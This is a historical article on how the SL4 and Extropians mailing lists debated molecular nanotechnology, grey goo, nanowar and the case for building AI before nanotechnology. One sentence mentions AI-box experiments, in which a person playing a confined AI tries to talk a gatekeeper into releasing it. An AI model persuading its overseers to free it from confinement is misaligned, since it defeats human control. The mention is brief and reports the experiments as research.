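# Nanotechnology and grey goo on the SL4 mailing list

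## Molecular nanotechnology and the list's place for it

SL4 was an email discussion list about the Singularity, by which its members meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and its consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), started the list in February 2000. Many members had become interested in such subjects through molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects with molecular machines that place atoms or molecules precisely. They thought that either AI or nanotechnology might destroy humanity, and they argued about which was more likely to do so and which should be developed first.

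Much of that argument took place on the Extropians list, an older mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human physical and mental limits. The two lists shared members and subjects but had different rules and readers, so posts to one don't show what was debated on the other.

### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler set out his proposal for a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chemists ordinarily mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide until enough react. Drexler wanted a machine that would hold a molecule and push it against the right spot on a workpiece, so that the bond formed only there. He called a machine that could build many kinds of structure this way, including copies of itself, an assembler.

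*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) reprints Drexler's description of the assembler at length. The assembler is a box supporting a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A reader behind the box takes instructions from a tape, which could be a polymer molecule with bumps along it, and turns them into arm movements and changes of tool. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. Drexler allowed about a million atoms for the device. To argue that it could work quickly, he cited enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second, and the size of the arm. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human one should be able to move back and forth about fifty million times faster, so a million movements a second would be slow for it.

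To copy itself, an assembler needs raw materials, energy, instructions, and machinery to handle them. Drexler added several more arms, chemical processors and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms, and estimated that the complete self-copying system would have under 150 million atoms. He rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

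If one machine makes a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds and the copies do not reproduce, it will make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2^36, or about 68.7 billion, in the same time. If each machine contains a billion carbon atoms, it weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so the whole population would weigh some 1.4 milligrams and still be hard to see. After 66 doublings, a little over 18 hours, it would weigh more than a ton, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day". If the doubling continued, the machines would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings, or 38 hours. Drexler placed his machine in a bottle of chemicals, and he knew that the chemicals would run out long before that.

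Copying would make the technology cheap. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a single assembler placing a million of them a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram. The 68.7 billion machines in the ten-hour example would need a little over eight days. The first assembler might cost a fortune to develop, but the rest, and whatever they made, would cost little more than their chemicals and energy.

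The danger comes from the same arithmetic. Anyone who has one such machine and a supply of materials can soon have as many as they like, with no large factory for others to notice. If a machine could use materials found outdoors instead of prepared chemicals, nothing in the doubling would stop it. This is the fear behind "grey goo", Drexler's phrase for self-copying machines that escape control and consume living matter. The bottle example shows how little time there would be to react to such a machine, though not that one is possible.

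Nobody has built an assembler, and some prominent chemists doubted that anyone could. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that the manipulating "fingers" would be too fat to place atoms one at a time. He later argued that working nanomachines would have to resemble enzymes and could operate only in water. Drexler, who had made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), replied that Smalley was attacking designs he had never proposed, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them in December 2003. In 2006 the US National Academies concluded that engineers could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds and efficiencies of real ones. The arguments about grey goo and nanotechnology war all start from the assumption that Drexler was right, or nearly right, about feasibility.

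### The Foresight Institute

In 1986, the year his book came out, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation meant to prepare society for nanotechnology and similar advances. By its own account, it was founded in the expectation of "both great opportunities and great dangers", and its task was to promote the opportunities and help avoid the dangers. In the 1980s and 1990s, the people most worried about runaway assemblers generally also wanted assemblers built.

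Yudkowsky belonged to this circle as a Foresight Senior Associate, a grade of supporter and not a staff post. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, in May 2000 he rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design document for a superhuman AI, in time for a Foresight gathering. He evidently wanted to reach an audience of nanotechnology enthusiasts.

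### Future Shock Levels

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four" and comes from a scale that Yudkowsky drew up in the late 1990s. "Future shock" was the writer Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. Yudkowsky sorted technologies by how much future shock they cause, and people by the highest level they can face calmly.

| Level | Examples | People at ease with it |
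|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Early adopters, programmers, readers of technology magazines |
| 2 | Medical immortality, interplanetary exploration, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, AI equal to a human, uploading a mind to a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
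| 4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond human, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians, who want to bring the Singularity about, and few others |

Foresight Institute shared the scale with its readers in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, inviting them to find the level they could meet with "calm acceptance". The editors suggested that readers had probably picked correctly if the levels below theirs seemed boring and those above seemed flaky. They said they were not endorsing any level as correct, and that better wording might make level 4 easier on newcomers.

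In an October 2000 post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone now took a shock level to mean what fascinated a person, when he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them. By his definition, he joked, New Agers stood at about minus three, since pyramids could still impress them.

Nanotechnology therefore sits one level below the subject of the list, alongside human-level AI. People who joined SL4 were expected to find assemblers unremarkable already. The scale ranks technologies only by strangeness, so a level 3 technology could still arrive before a level 4 one or kill more people.

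A later LessWrong essay, *shock levels are point estimates*, points out that people's shock levels mostly go up, although a well-informed person should not be able to predict which way their own estimates will move. Its explanation is that people imagine the single most likely future, which includes every technology they think more likely than not and leaves out the rest. A newcomer who gives most speculative technologies well under a 50% chance will picture a future with almost none of them, then add them one at a time as they read more. If that is right, a level 4 reader's calm partly reflects how people picture the future and is poor evidence that the Singularity is near.

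### The 1996 forecast

Yudkowsky's *Nanotechnology* (1996) is better evidence of his view of timing than the scale is, and it predates SL4 by more than three years. It is an open letter to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine, and Yudkowsky posted it to the Extropians list on 28 November, when he was seventeen. He told the technologist that he had seen the "materialist Utopia" side of the subject but missed something far more powerful, the technologies that enhance intelligence.

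The letter contains a six-line forecast of the Singularity. Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or between 16 and 17 doublings. With one doubling every eighteen months, computers close it in about 25 years, near the end of 2021. He supposed that computers then do the research themselves, and that each doubling takes eighteen months of their subjective time, which runs faster as they speed up. The first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to three years. That gives a Singularity in about 2025, the date in the letter.

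Yudkowsky therefore thought the world of Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which ordinary people live with advanced nanotechnology, was "really quite unlikely". By the time nanotechnology became that familiar, "the era of merely human intelligences would be long gone." His claim was only that human society would have no time to settle into life with mature nanotechnology. He did not write that the Singularity would come before the first assembler.

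He did not defend the arithmetic very hard either. He called the arguments "actually totally implausible", too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. The point about the dish applies the objection of the bottle running dry to computing power, since doubling stops when something runs out. He answered that intelligent machines might find ways round the limits that stop bacteria, but he gave no reason to think they would find enough.

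In the letter, Yudkowsky corrected an enthusiast for not being enthusiastic enough and did not discuss danger. The idea that people should build AI first because nanotechnology might kill them appears in his later writing.

### The list from 2000 to 2011

Before SL4 Yudkowsky tried a different kind of list. In Yudkowsky's *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), an Extropians post of 5 April, he reported three repeated complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. His remedy was a list on which he approved each subscriber himself. It would deal in projects, business proposals and requests for help, and its charter ruled out futuristic debate, philosophy and the question whether a given future was desirable at all. He set the launch for 11 April 1999. (The charter in the same message has "Sunday, March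 11th", and Timelines repeats the March date, but 11 March was a Thursday.)

This left no specialised place to argue about the Singularity itself, and SL4 became one. Issa Rice, who wrote the first version of Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, dates the first message to 6 February 2000, citing the index of the list's archive. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* gives "around 2001", which is too late. In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. From then on, SL4 was one of the places where the institute talked to its supporters. Yudkowsky posted drafts and progress reports there, and the institute sent out its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, through the list in May 2004.

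In the LessWrong post *my recollection of how this all got started*, an early subscriber recalls finding the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably through "nanobots or cryonics", and describes SL4 as the place where people split off to discuss the most shocking ideas. The main one was artificial general intelligence, AI able to do what a human mind can do across the board. A message from the time is consistent with this account. On 19 April 2001, in the Extropians thread *Making HAL Your Pal*, Arctic Fox recommended SL4's recent archives to another member, listing as topics an open-source seed AI (an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly), the public's reaction to the Singularity, and how the institute should handle the press. The list did not include nanotechnology, though one message is weak evidence about a year of traffic.

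Other regular posters included Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had already started a list on the idea that all possible universes exist. He had several long exchanges with Yudkowsky on SL4. Justin Corwin reported there on his AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out of confinement. Rolf Nelson proposed an idea on the list for deterring hostile AIs.

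When the Extropians list introduced an approval procedure for newcomers, Yudkowsky objected there on 3 November 2000 that barriers to entry would kill the list, and that it needed moderators more willing to use their power. He ran SL4 on that principle. Yudkowsky's *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), a notice he sent to the Extropians list on 8 February, describes SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. The chat ran on a server lent by the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the Extropians list. SL4's website later advertised the chat room as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the mailing list. One long-time reader complained afterwards that SL4 had had too little moderation and that the same discussions kept coming back.

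SL4's end is harder to date than its beginning. Yudkowsky lost patience with the level of argument and largely stopped posting. From late 2006 he wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 he started LessWrong, where much of the conversation moved. On 13 March 2011 a member proposed formally closing SL4, calling it long defunct, and got a mixed and muted response. By his count, LessWrong was then about a thousand times as active. He unsubscribed some weeks later, after seeing only spam on the list since his proposal. SL4 was therefore defunct in practice by the spring of 2011, though it was not formally closed then.

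The SL4 list has ended, but its messages are still available. Yudkowsky kept the archive as plain web pages, first on his own website and then on the list's. In May 2011 a member copied the whole site in case the domain lapsed, and Wei Dai now hosts a mirror where readers can open individual posts. Posts to the Extropians list from the same years, including the 1996 letter, survive in a separate archive.

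## Grey goo, deliberate release and nanotechnology war

Arguments about nanotechnology on the mailing lists often conflated three disasters. Self-copying machines might escape by accident, somebody might release them on purpose, or rival states might fight a nanowar with molecular weapons. A precaution against one can be useless against another. Careful engineering may prevent an accident, but it won't stop an enemy who wants the machines to spread, and states could fight a nanowar without releasing any self-copying machines.

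The posts about goo and arms races discussed below appeared on the Extropians list. Michael Wilson raised a different danger on SL4 on 1 October 2004, in an exchange with a member who wanted molecular nanotechnology before AI. Wilson wrote that molecular nanotechnology would make computers so powerful that "hopeful fools" could wipe out the world from a basement by breeding an AI they did not understand.

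### Meanings of "grey goo"

In a post to the Extropians list on 18 April 1999, Lyle Burkhead quoted another member, Mitchell Porter, who defined grey goo as "microscopic, nonbiological, free-living replicators" hardy and prolific enough to threaten most life on Earth. "Free-living" means that the goo has to find its own materials and energy outdoors, unlike the machine in Drexler's bottle.

Grey goo could displace living things without attacking them. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, quotes an example from *Engines of Creation* in which artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Freitas preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, to "grey goo".

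Other colours came into use, not always consistently. In January 1999 Yudkowsky used "red goo" for replicators built as weapons. In an Extropians post of 9 January 2001, Butler (2001), in *Gray Goo discussion [convo excerpt + reply]*, used it for altered organisms that attack animals, and "green goo" for ones that attack plants. Michael Butler thought he had coined both terms. He thought the biological kinds were much more likely, and did not want to hide that by calling everything that replicates and kills people grey goo.

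### Accidental release

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the April issue of *Wired*, brought the idea of a grey goo accident to a wide public. Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require little more than knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. He wrote that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, a policy he called relinquishment.

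A laboratory accident could destroy the biosphere only if somebody built a self-copying machine that could live on what it found outdoors, the machine escaped, its controls failed, and it multiplied faster than living things could resist it or people could respond. The ability to live outdoors is the most doubtful of these conditions, because a manufacturer has no obvious reason to include it. According to an old objection, nanotechnology escaping into nature would be like a car going wild and learning to live off tree sap. Yudkowsky answered on the Extropians list on 25 October 2000, "The day cars learn to reproduce, I'll start worrying about it." This answers only part of the objection. Reproduction makes evolution possible, but a car that could reproduce only from finished parts would still be a long way from digesting sap, and most copying errors would break it.

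Existing life is another obstacle. Bacteria are already free-living replicators, and billions of years of natural selection have not enabled them to consume everything else. Burkhead, in his reply to Porter, said that microscopic life would have no more advantage over large life in future than it has now. An artificial replicator would therefore need some ability that bacteria lack. An engineer could plausibly provide one by making many changes at once, whereas evolution has to proceed by small steps that each survive. A diamond-hard machine might have no natural predators, for instance. But somebody would still have to show that such a machine can feed itself and reproduce quickly, which a list of superior materials does not do.

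Freitas, then a researcher at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers, assumed that a suitable machine existed and asked how fast such machines could consume the biosphere. The main limit in his analysis is waste heat. Turning living matter into machines takes energy, about 100 megajoules per kilogram on his estimate, and that energy ends up warming the surroundings. The total heat depends on the amount of biomass, so machines that finish in half the time must give off heat twice as fast. If they work slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global warming, which Freitas put near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, they need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would be detected sooner. He concluded that in every scenario he had examined, vigilant authorities would have time to detect the machines and deploy defences, and he recommended constant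 infrared surveillance from satellites.

This is much slower than the hours and days of the doubling example, but the figure of 20 months can be misleading because a population that keeps doubling produces most of its heat at the end. Ten doublings before the finish, the machines have consumed only about a thousandth of their eventual total. The planet's average temperature would therefore give poor warning, and the defenders would need to find small hot spots much earlier. One contributor to the Extropians discussion of the paper, in May 2000, thought existing sensors could already do this. Governments could launch an infrared space telescope and point it at the Earth, the contributor wrote, and with enough monitoring "we would know the *day*" anyone released the machines.

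In an Extropians post of 14 May 2000, Yudkowsky argued that even if the paper was "entirely true in every detail", it did not follow that there was a safe path to nanotechnology. He expected the first important nanoweapons to be aircraft made of diamond-like materials, followed by mass launches of nuclear weapons grown in vats. Humanity would have to survive those before anyone got the chance to "dust the biosphere". Freitas had calculated how one kind of disaster would unfold, but a government deciding whether to develop the technology would have to consider the others too.

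Butler thought Joy should have looked for faults in such work instead of warning in general terms. He said Joy was arguing from ideas comparable to those of 1985 to 1988 and had ignored twelve years of later thinking. The complaint is partly unfair, because the main item Butler recommended, Freitas's paper, came out in the same spring as Joy's essay. Butler suspected that the paper had flaws and invited the list to look for them.

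Chris Phoenix and Drexler disputed the premise that Freitas had accepted. Their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" appeared in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarized its message that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. Tiny fabricating machines would be fixed inside a factory, which would take in prepared chemicals and follow instructions from outside. One factory could make the parts for another, so output could still grow exponentially, but no machine inside could leave, use natural materials or copy itself unaided.

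If they were right, the cheaper design is also the safer one, and an accident becomes very unlikely. *Gray Goo is a Small Issue*, published in December 2003 by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, had made a similar case. A goo machine would have to survive outdoors, move around, convert whatever it found into materials and power, and carry a computer large enough to hold its own blueprint. A factory machine needs none of these abilities, and nobody would add them all by accident.

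*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for the paper, presents this as something Drexler now "admits". But in a comment for the *Journal of Nanobiotechnology*, Drexler called the goo scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of a few quite different statements in his first book, and said that the ideas behind even those statements were obsolete by the time of *Nanosystems* in 1992. By his account, Joy and much of the Extropians list spent years worrying about a design he had already replaced. But the argument covers only what a sensible manufacturer would build. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a dangerous replicator on purpose, though with great difficulty.

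### Deliberate release

Deliberate release would explain why anyone would build a machine that can live outdoors. In this scenario, a state or a small group acquires molecular manufacturing, designs a free-living replicator, tests it without being noticed, and releases it widely enough to overwhelm any defence. It is doubtful that people able to do all this would choose goo, since other weapons would be easier to make and control.

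Charlie Stross, a British writer, stressed the difference between accidental and deliberate release in his reply to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list on 15 May 2000. He expected most outbreaks to be side effects of experiments, but thought a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, might set out to make goo. Its machines would probably be hidden and much more efficient than any that arose from a chance mutation. This makes Freitas's calculation less reassuring, because a designer who knows about heat monitoring can try to keep the machines growing slowly enough to avoid detection. But slower growth also gives everyone else more time to find them by other means.

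Joy added that an attacker need not be suicidal, because a weapon might affect only one region or one genetically distinct group. Greg Burch, vice president of the Extropy Institute, wrote on the Extropians list on 18 April 1999 that molecular technology "well short of a general-purpose assembler" could damage the ecology of a whole planet. He compared it to computer viruses, which cause havoc without general intelligence. He thought it irresponsible to give details in public, which makes his claim hard to judge. A computer virus spreads through millions of similar machines that will run its instructions, and a molecular device would need an equally favourable host.

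Living cells are such hosts, so Butler considered biology the nearer danger. He wrote that it "already has the replication trick down" and imagined something like Ebola spreading to all mammals. Stross's example, which also needs no machines built atom by atom, was wasps with genes for a nerve poison and radio links to one another. An invading army could take a city and then find that anyone in its uniform died on stepping outside without protective clothing.

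A member who signed as Steve drew a more hopeful conclusion on the Extropians list in early 2001. He noted that military researchers had mostly studied germs that do not pass easily between people, so that the effects stay where the attacker wants them, though he conceded that the Soviet Union had made smallpox into a weapon. He argued that because a wild replicator is much harder to build than a specialised weapon, defences could be ready before the first such replicator escaped, as long as nobody suppressed the research.

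Drexler had proposed "active shields", defensive machines that would patrol for dangerous replicators much as an immune system does. In an Extropians post of 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky called them "a pipe dream". He thought they might cope with malfunctioning assemblers but not with deliberate attacks, writing that "military red goo will win every single time". He gave no detailed reason for this in the post.

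Billy Brown, whom he was answering, thought the energy supply favoured the defenders. Goo would have to live on organic matter and sunlight, so it could not grow much faster than ordinary microbes, while factories powered by the electricity grid could mass-produce machines to fight it. Eugene Leitl replied on 9 January, asking whether the grid ran on "magical fairy-dust", and said that sunlight supplies up to a kilowatt per square metre over a vast area.

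World electricity generation in 1999 averaged about 1.7 terawatts, roughly what full midday sun delivers to 1,700 square kilometres, a square about 41 kilometres on a side. Goo that captured a tenth of the light would need ten times that area to collect as much power. Defenders who could use the whole grid would therefore have more power than a small outbreak but far less than a global one, so Brown's argument holds only if they find the goo early.

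In a March 2002 Extropians post, a member who signed as Dan imagined an attacker's 10^23 nanobots scattering and waiting to outlast any defence. If each had the mass of Drexler's billion-atom machine, they would weigh about 2,000 tonnes in total. Dan thought that defence might win or force a stalemate if both sides made equal effort, but asked who was then developing defensive nanotechnology.

### Arms races and nanowar

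The main argument about war came from the physicist Mark Gubrud, whose 1997 paper "Nanotechnology and International Security" is in the Foresight Institute's archives. He wrote that nuclear weapons had produced "a strategic stalemate" and argued that self-copying factories would upset it, because a country could expand its arsenal as fast as its factories could multiply.

If two rivals of roughly equal strength have such factories, a short head start could grow into a decisive lead, so each is under pressure to start a full-scale build-up before the other does. As the new forces crowd together at sea and in space, the side that strikes first gains an advantage. Each side knows the other would gain by striking first, so a crisis that neither wanted can end in war. Gubrud said the same of any military production fully automated by advanced AI, so replacing nanotechnology with AI would not by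 itself remove the danger.

Yudkowsky called this the "only halfway sane analysis" he had seen. In the post of 5 January 1999 he claimed that nanotechnology would be far more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less visible warning, and that it offered a better first strike and larger rewards for using it. Deterrence through the threat of mutual destruction would therefore fail. He also thought that nuclear powers might attack first to stop a rival from getting nanotechnology. This could happen even if nanoweapons did not work, because a nuclear power would only need to believe that a rival would soon have them.

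Brown thought civilisation would survive a nuclear war. The war might kill an enormous number of people and push industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, but the survivors would recover and still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky asked whether they would stand a better chance the second time. He guessed that the means to build nanotechnology would return quickly and that public fear of technology would hold back intelligence enhancement more than weapons, so the first catastrophe would set up another. Neither had much evidence for his prediction.

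The weakest premise in the case for nanowar is that striking first would give the attacker an advantage. A first strike is attractive only if it destroys most of the enemy's ability to hit back. Yet Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list in the same month that nanobots could link together into robots of any size, repair themselves, and "disintegrate into a cloud of dust if anyone comes looking". Such weapons would be very hard to eliminate in a surprise attack. If they survived, the enemy could still threaten to retaliate, and deterrence might work. To defend his conclusion, he would have to show that an attack could disable the enemy's government or factories before its scattered weapons could respond, or that the attacker could not be identified.

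The economist Robin Hanson doubted the argument on more general grounds. He had modelled how machine intelligence would affect growth and wages, and in late 1998 Yudkowsky, citing Gubrud, objected on the Extropians list that "the flip side of rapid progress is incredibly destructive wars". Hanson, who had read Gubrud and corresponded with him at length, took his thesis to be that new technology makes military affairs unstable. He did not find it very convincing, because it was not clear that wars had become worse over the past thousand years, even though technology was now changing much faster. He added that even if Gubrud was right, a prediction of war did not contradict a prediction about wages.

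The historical point is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's sweeping sentence. It is less effective against Gubrud, who did not claim that every new weapon is destabilising and credited nuclear weapons with producing a stalemate. His argument was about self-replicating weapons factories, and a thousand years of history contain no examples of those. An unclear trend in past wars also does not rule out a single war far worse than any before it.

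By 2004 Phoenix and Drexler also considered an arms race a more serious worry than goo, because weapons that do not replicate are easier to build and more likely to attract funding. In an Extropians post of 15 March, Yudkowsky (2000) had already told someone who was trying to prevent a nanowar that "in the long run, the task is hopeless". He asked them to delay it until at least a couple of years after the invention of computers built with nanotechnology.

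### Whether anyone could leap ahead

Many of these scenarios assume that someone moves from ordinary chemistry to mature nanotechnology almost overnight, while everyone else is still defenceless. Brown rejected this on the Extropians list in late 1998. He wrote that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would ever get far ahead of the rest. The comparison is too strong for Drexler's million-atom assembler, which would have fewer atoms than the shuttle had parts (some two and a half million). But a machine with few parts can still be very hard to design, especially when nobody has built anything like it.

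In *Goo prophylaxis*, an Extropians post of 27 August, Carl Feynman (1997) disputed the usual story that an army facing an aggressor with diamondoid machines, made of stiff, diamond-like material, would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship. He argued that a precise assembler has to be stiff, and that it takes a stiff assembler to build a stiffer one. Engineers would therefore have to start with materials like protein and work up through something like Kevlar, then quartz, then sapphire, to diamond. Each step would need "thousands of genius-years" and would produce useful technology of its own. By the time anyone had diamondoid weapons, the world would have had years of experience in fighting with the earlier kinds.

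Yudkowsky moved some way towards this view on 12 July 2000, when he suggested on the Extropians list that nanomaterials would start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram, with prices falling about tenfold a year, instead of "Surprise! Everything is a dollar a kilo!" On those figures, the price would still reach a dollar a kilo in six to nine years. That is slower than an overnight revolution, but still fast compared with the time governments usually take to negotiate arms control.

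The evidence so far favours the sceptics. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a later review of the research, finds some of the attacks on Drexler unfair but describes extreme engineering obstacles that may prove insurmountable. If assemblers are impossible, neither Drexler's form of grey goo nor a war fought with assembler-built weapons can happen. If they are merely difficult to build, slow progress reduces the risk of goo and of a single power seizing the world, because others have time to prepare. It does much less to prevent the kind of war Gubrud described, because he expected an arms race between near-equals, and rivals who advance together remain near-equals.

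Slow progress also depends on human engineers continuing to do the design work. In January 1999 Brown told the Extropians list that he expected design costs to fall gradually from billions of dollars to nothing, and that military nanotechnology would have "a price tag" along the way. He could see arguments for the transition taking "anything from a few decades to a few minutes", depending on how hard it was to build AI and enhance human intelligence.

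## The argument for building AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wanted to speed up AI research, whose pace Brown thought so hard to predict. In *Major Technologies*, posted to Extropians on 5 January, Yudkowsky (1999) expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. In a second post that evening, he called the quick kill humanity's "primary hope of survival". He proposed an open-source project on the scale of Linux and intended to oversee it himself.

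Yudkowsky turned this into a strategy in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). Most of the document deals with programming tools, fundraising, publicity and running a non-profit institute, but a short argument about nanotechnology explains why he was in a hurry. After the Singularity Institute started in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete because he now thought a private team might build the AI without first creating an industry. He was still defending the nanotechnology argument on the Extropians list in 2001.

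### The premises

The first premise is that nanotechnology is the technology "most likely to wipe out the human race", and the danger Yudkowsky had in mind was war. On 27 November 1999 he told the Extropians list that grey goo did not worry him, because any "half-sane designer" could avoid it, but that nanowar did worry him, especially now that he was reading about the two world wars. The plan cites Gubrud's paper as convincing and predicts that powerful organisations will rush to develop weapons, then use them for blackmail or attack. But the basis for forecasting extinction is weak, since Yudkowsky admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos" and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through.

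The second premise is that nobody can stop nanotechnology. A member who signed as den Otter asked why Yudkowsky did nothing to oppose a technology he expected to blow up the world. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, an Extropians post of 5 August, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he could only hold back the people he could influence, who were "probably the best of all evils", and that if Zyvex gave up, somebody less careful would carry on. The plan has a similar general rule, which is to assume that at least one person in any large group will do the thing you fear.

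The third premise is that a superintelligence could contain the danger. The plan's stated goal is for at least one mind beyond the human level to exist with enough power to prevent catastrophe. It follows that people should, if they can, build such a mind before anyone has nanoweapons. Yudkowsky thought they could, because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate.

The plan therefore assumes that a determined minority can bring AI forward by ten years or more, while the rest of the world cannot hold nanotechnology back. These assumptions are more consistent than they seem, because it takes only one successful project to speed up a technology and one defector to defeat a ban. But if someone in a large group will always do the dangerous thing, someone will also build AI carelessly, and the plan works only if the careful builders finish first.

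### The forecasts

Yudkowsky dated technologies in "CRNS" ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, meaning the year in which a technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies sped it up. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015, and adjusted that date for later progress. He estimated a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

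He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020. If half of the remaining 5% lies after 2020, he gave nanotechnology about a one in forty chance of arriving later than that, so it was almost certain to come before AI unless somebody intervened. He set a target of 2005 to 2010 for AI. Some members preferred uploading because it would make a human being the first superintelligence, but he estimated that it would arrive in 2040 and considered that gap impossible to close.

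Den Otter quoted even gloomier figures from Yudkowsky on the Extropians list on 25 March 1999. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He thought the most realistic dates were 2020 for a seed AI that surpassed humans and before 2015 for nanowar. The earliest possible dates he gave were 2006 for Elisson, his own AI project, and 2003 for nanowar. "I really don't think we can afford to be choosy," he wrote about which kind of Singularity to accept.

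All of these dates have passed without a nanowar or an assembler. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a later assessment by the charity evaluator GiveWell, still discusses what would follow "if created". Building AI first was not the reason, because nobody had built a seed AI by 2010 either. Yudkowsky's 95% range for nanotechnology was wrong, but his claim that nanotechnology would lead to war remains untested.

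Others shared his optimism about the engineering. In September 2000 Samantha Atkins told the Extropians list that the average estimate for basic assemblers had fallen since March from more than 20 years to about 12. Such a fast drop probably reflects enthusiasm more than laboratory results. Another member replied, "Your average is not my average," and pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the necessary chemical reactions would suffice for a machine to copy itself.

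### Whether nanotechnology could win the race

Dan Fabulich (2000) disagreed with the plan's treatment of the two technologies as competitors. In *No nanotech before AI*, an Extropians post of 11 July, he argued that nanotechnology would need AI before it could do anything interesting. It could not beat AI, he wrote, "because you have to use AI to cross the finish line". He compared assemblers with the robots builders already have, which can lift and cut, though nobody gives them a pile of metal and concrete and tells them to make a skyscraper. Engineers with the first assembler would likewise have excellent manipulators but no way to automate the job. He thought they might not solve that problem within the century unless an AI solved it for them.

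Drexler had said something similar in *Engines of Creation*. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, which calls the question of whether AI or nanotechnology comes first "perennial", says he expected automated design systems to produce nanosystems too complex for human designers.

Two days into the thread, Hanson supported Fabulich, arguing that building a bridge takes intelligence, as designing one does, and that scattering "nanodust" over the plans would not remove that need. John Clark replied that a machine handling atoms has a much simpler task than a worker on an assembly line, and that otherwise "biology wouldn't exist". Both have a point, since cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself without understanding, which is the ability goo needs, but not that it can build a bridge to order. Fabulich's argument is therefore more reassuring about Drexler's factories than about runaway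 replicators.

Yudkowsky accepted part of it on 12 July. He wrote that teams of engineers might have to assemble anything more complicated than plain diamond by hand, with automation coming later. Hanson told him this was already a popular view among the nanotechnology researchers around the US National Science Foundation. But Yudkowsky thought plain diamond was enough to upset the military balance. Automated production of it would give a country superior fighter jets, and machines that separate isotopes and mass-produce nuclear weapons would follow "not too long after that".

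Robert Bradbury disputed this the same day. He wrote that diamond missiles could shoot down diamond jets, and that a country that could enrich uranium cheaply would still have to get it past inspectors and satellites. He estimated that the United States was two to ten years ahead of other countries and asked Yudkowsky why that should change. He also argued that the development of biological weapons had not led any country to use its nuclear weapons, and he saw no reason to expect nanoweapons to be different.

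The precedent counts against the claim that nuclear powers would attack just because a rival was developing something terrible. It is weaker evidence against Gubrud's argument about first strikes. Germs act slowly and cannot destroy missiles in their silos, so a rival's biological weapons do not force a government to use its nuclear weapons or lose them. If nanoweapons could disarm an enemy, the pressure to strike first would be greater. An American lead would not have comforted Yudkowsky either. In his August 1999 post, he had imagined the US government confiscating the technology from Zyvex and then either conquering the world or keeping the secret until it leaked and somebody launched a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

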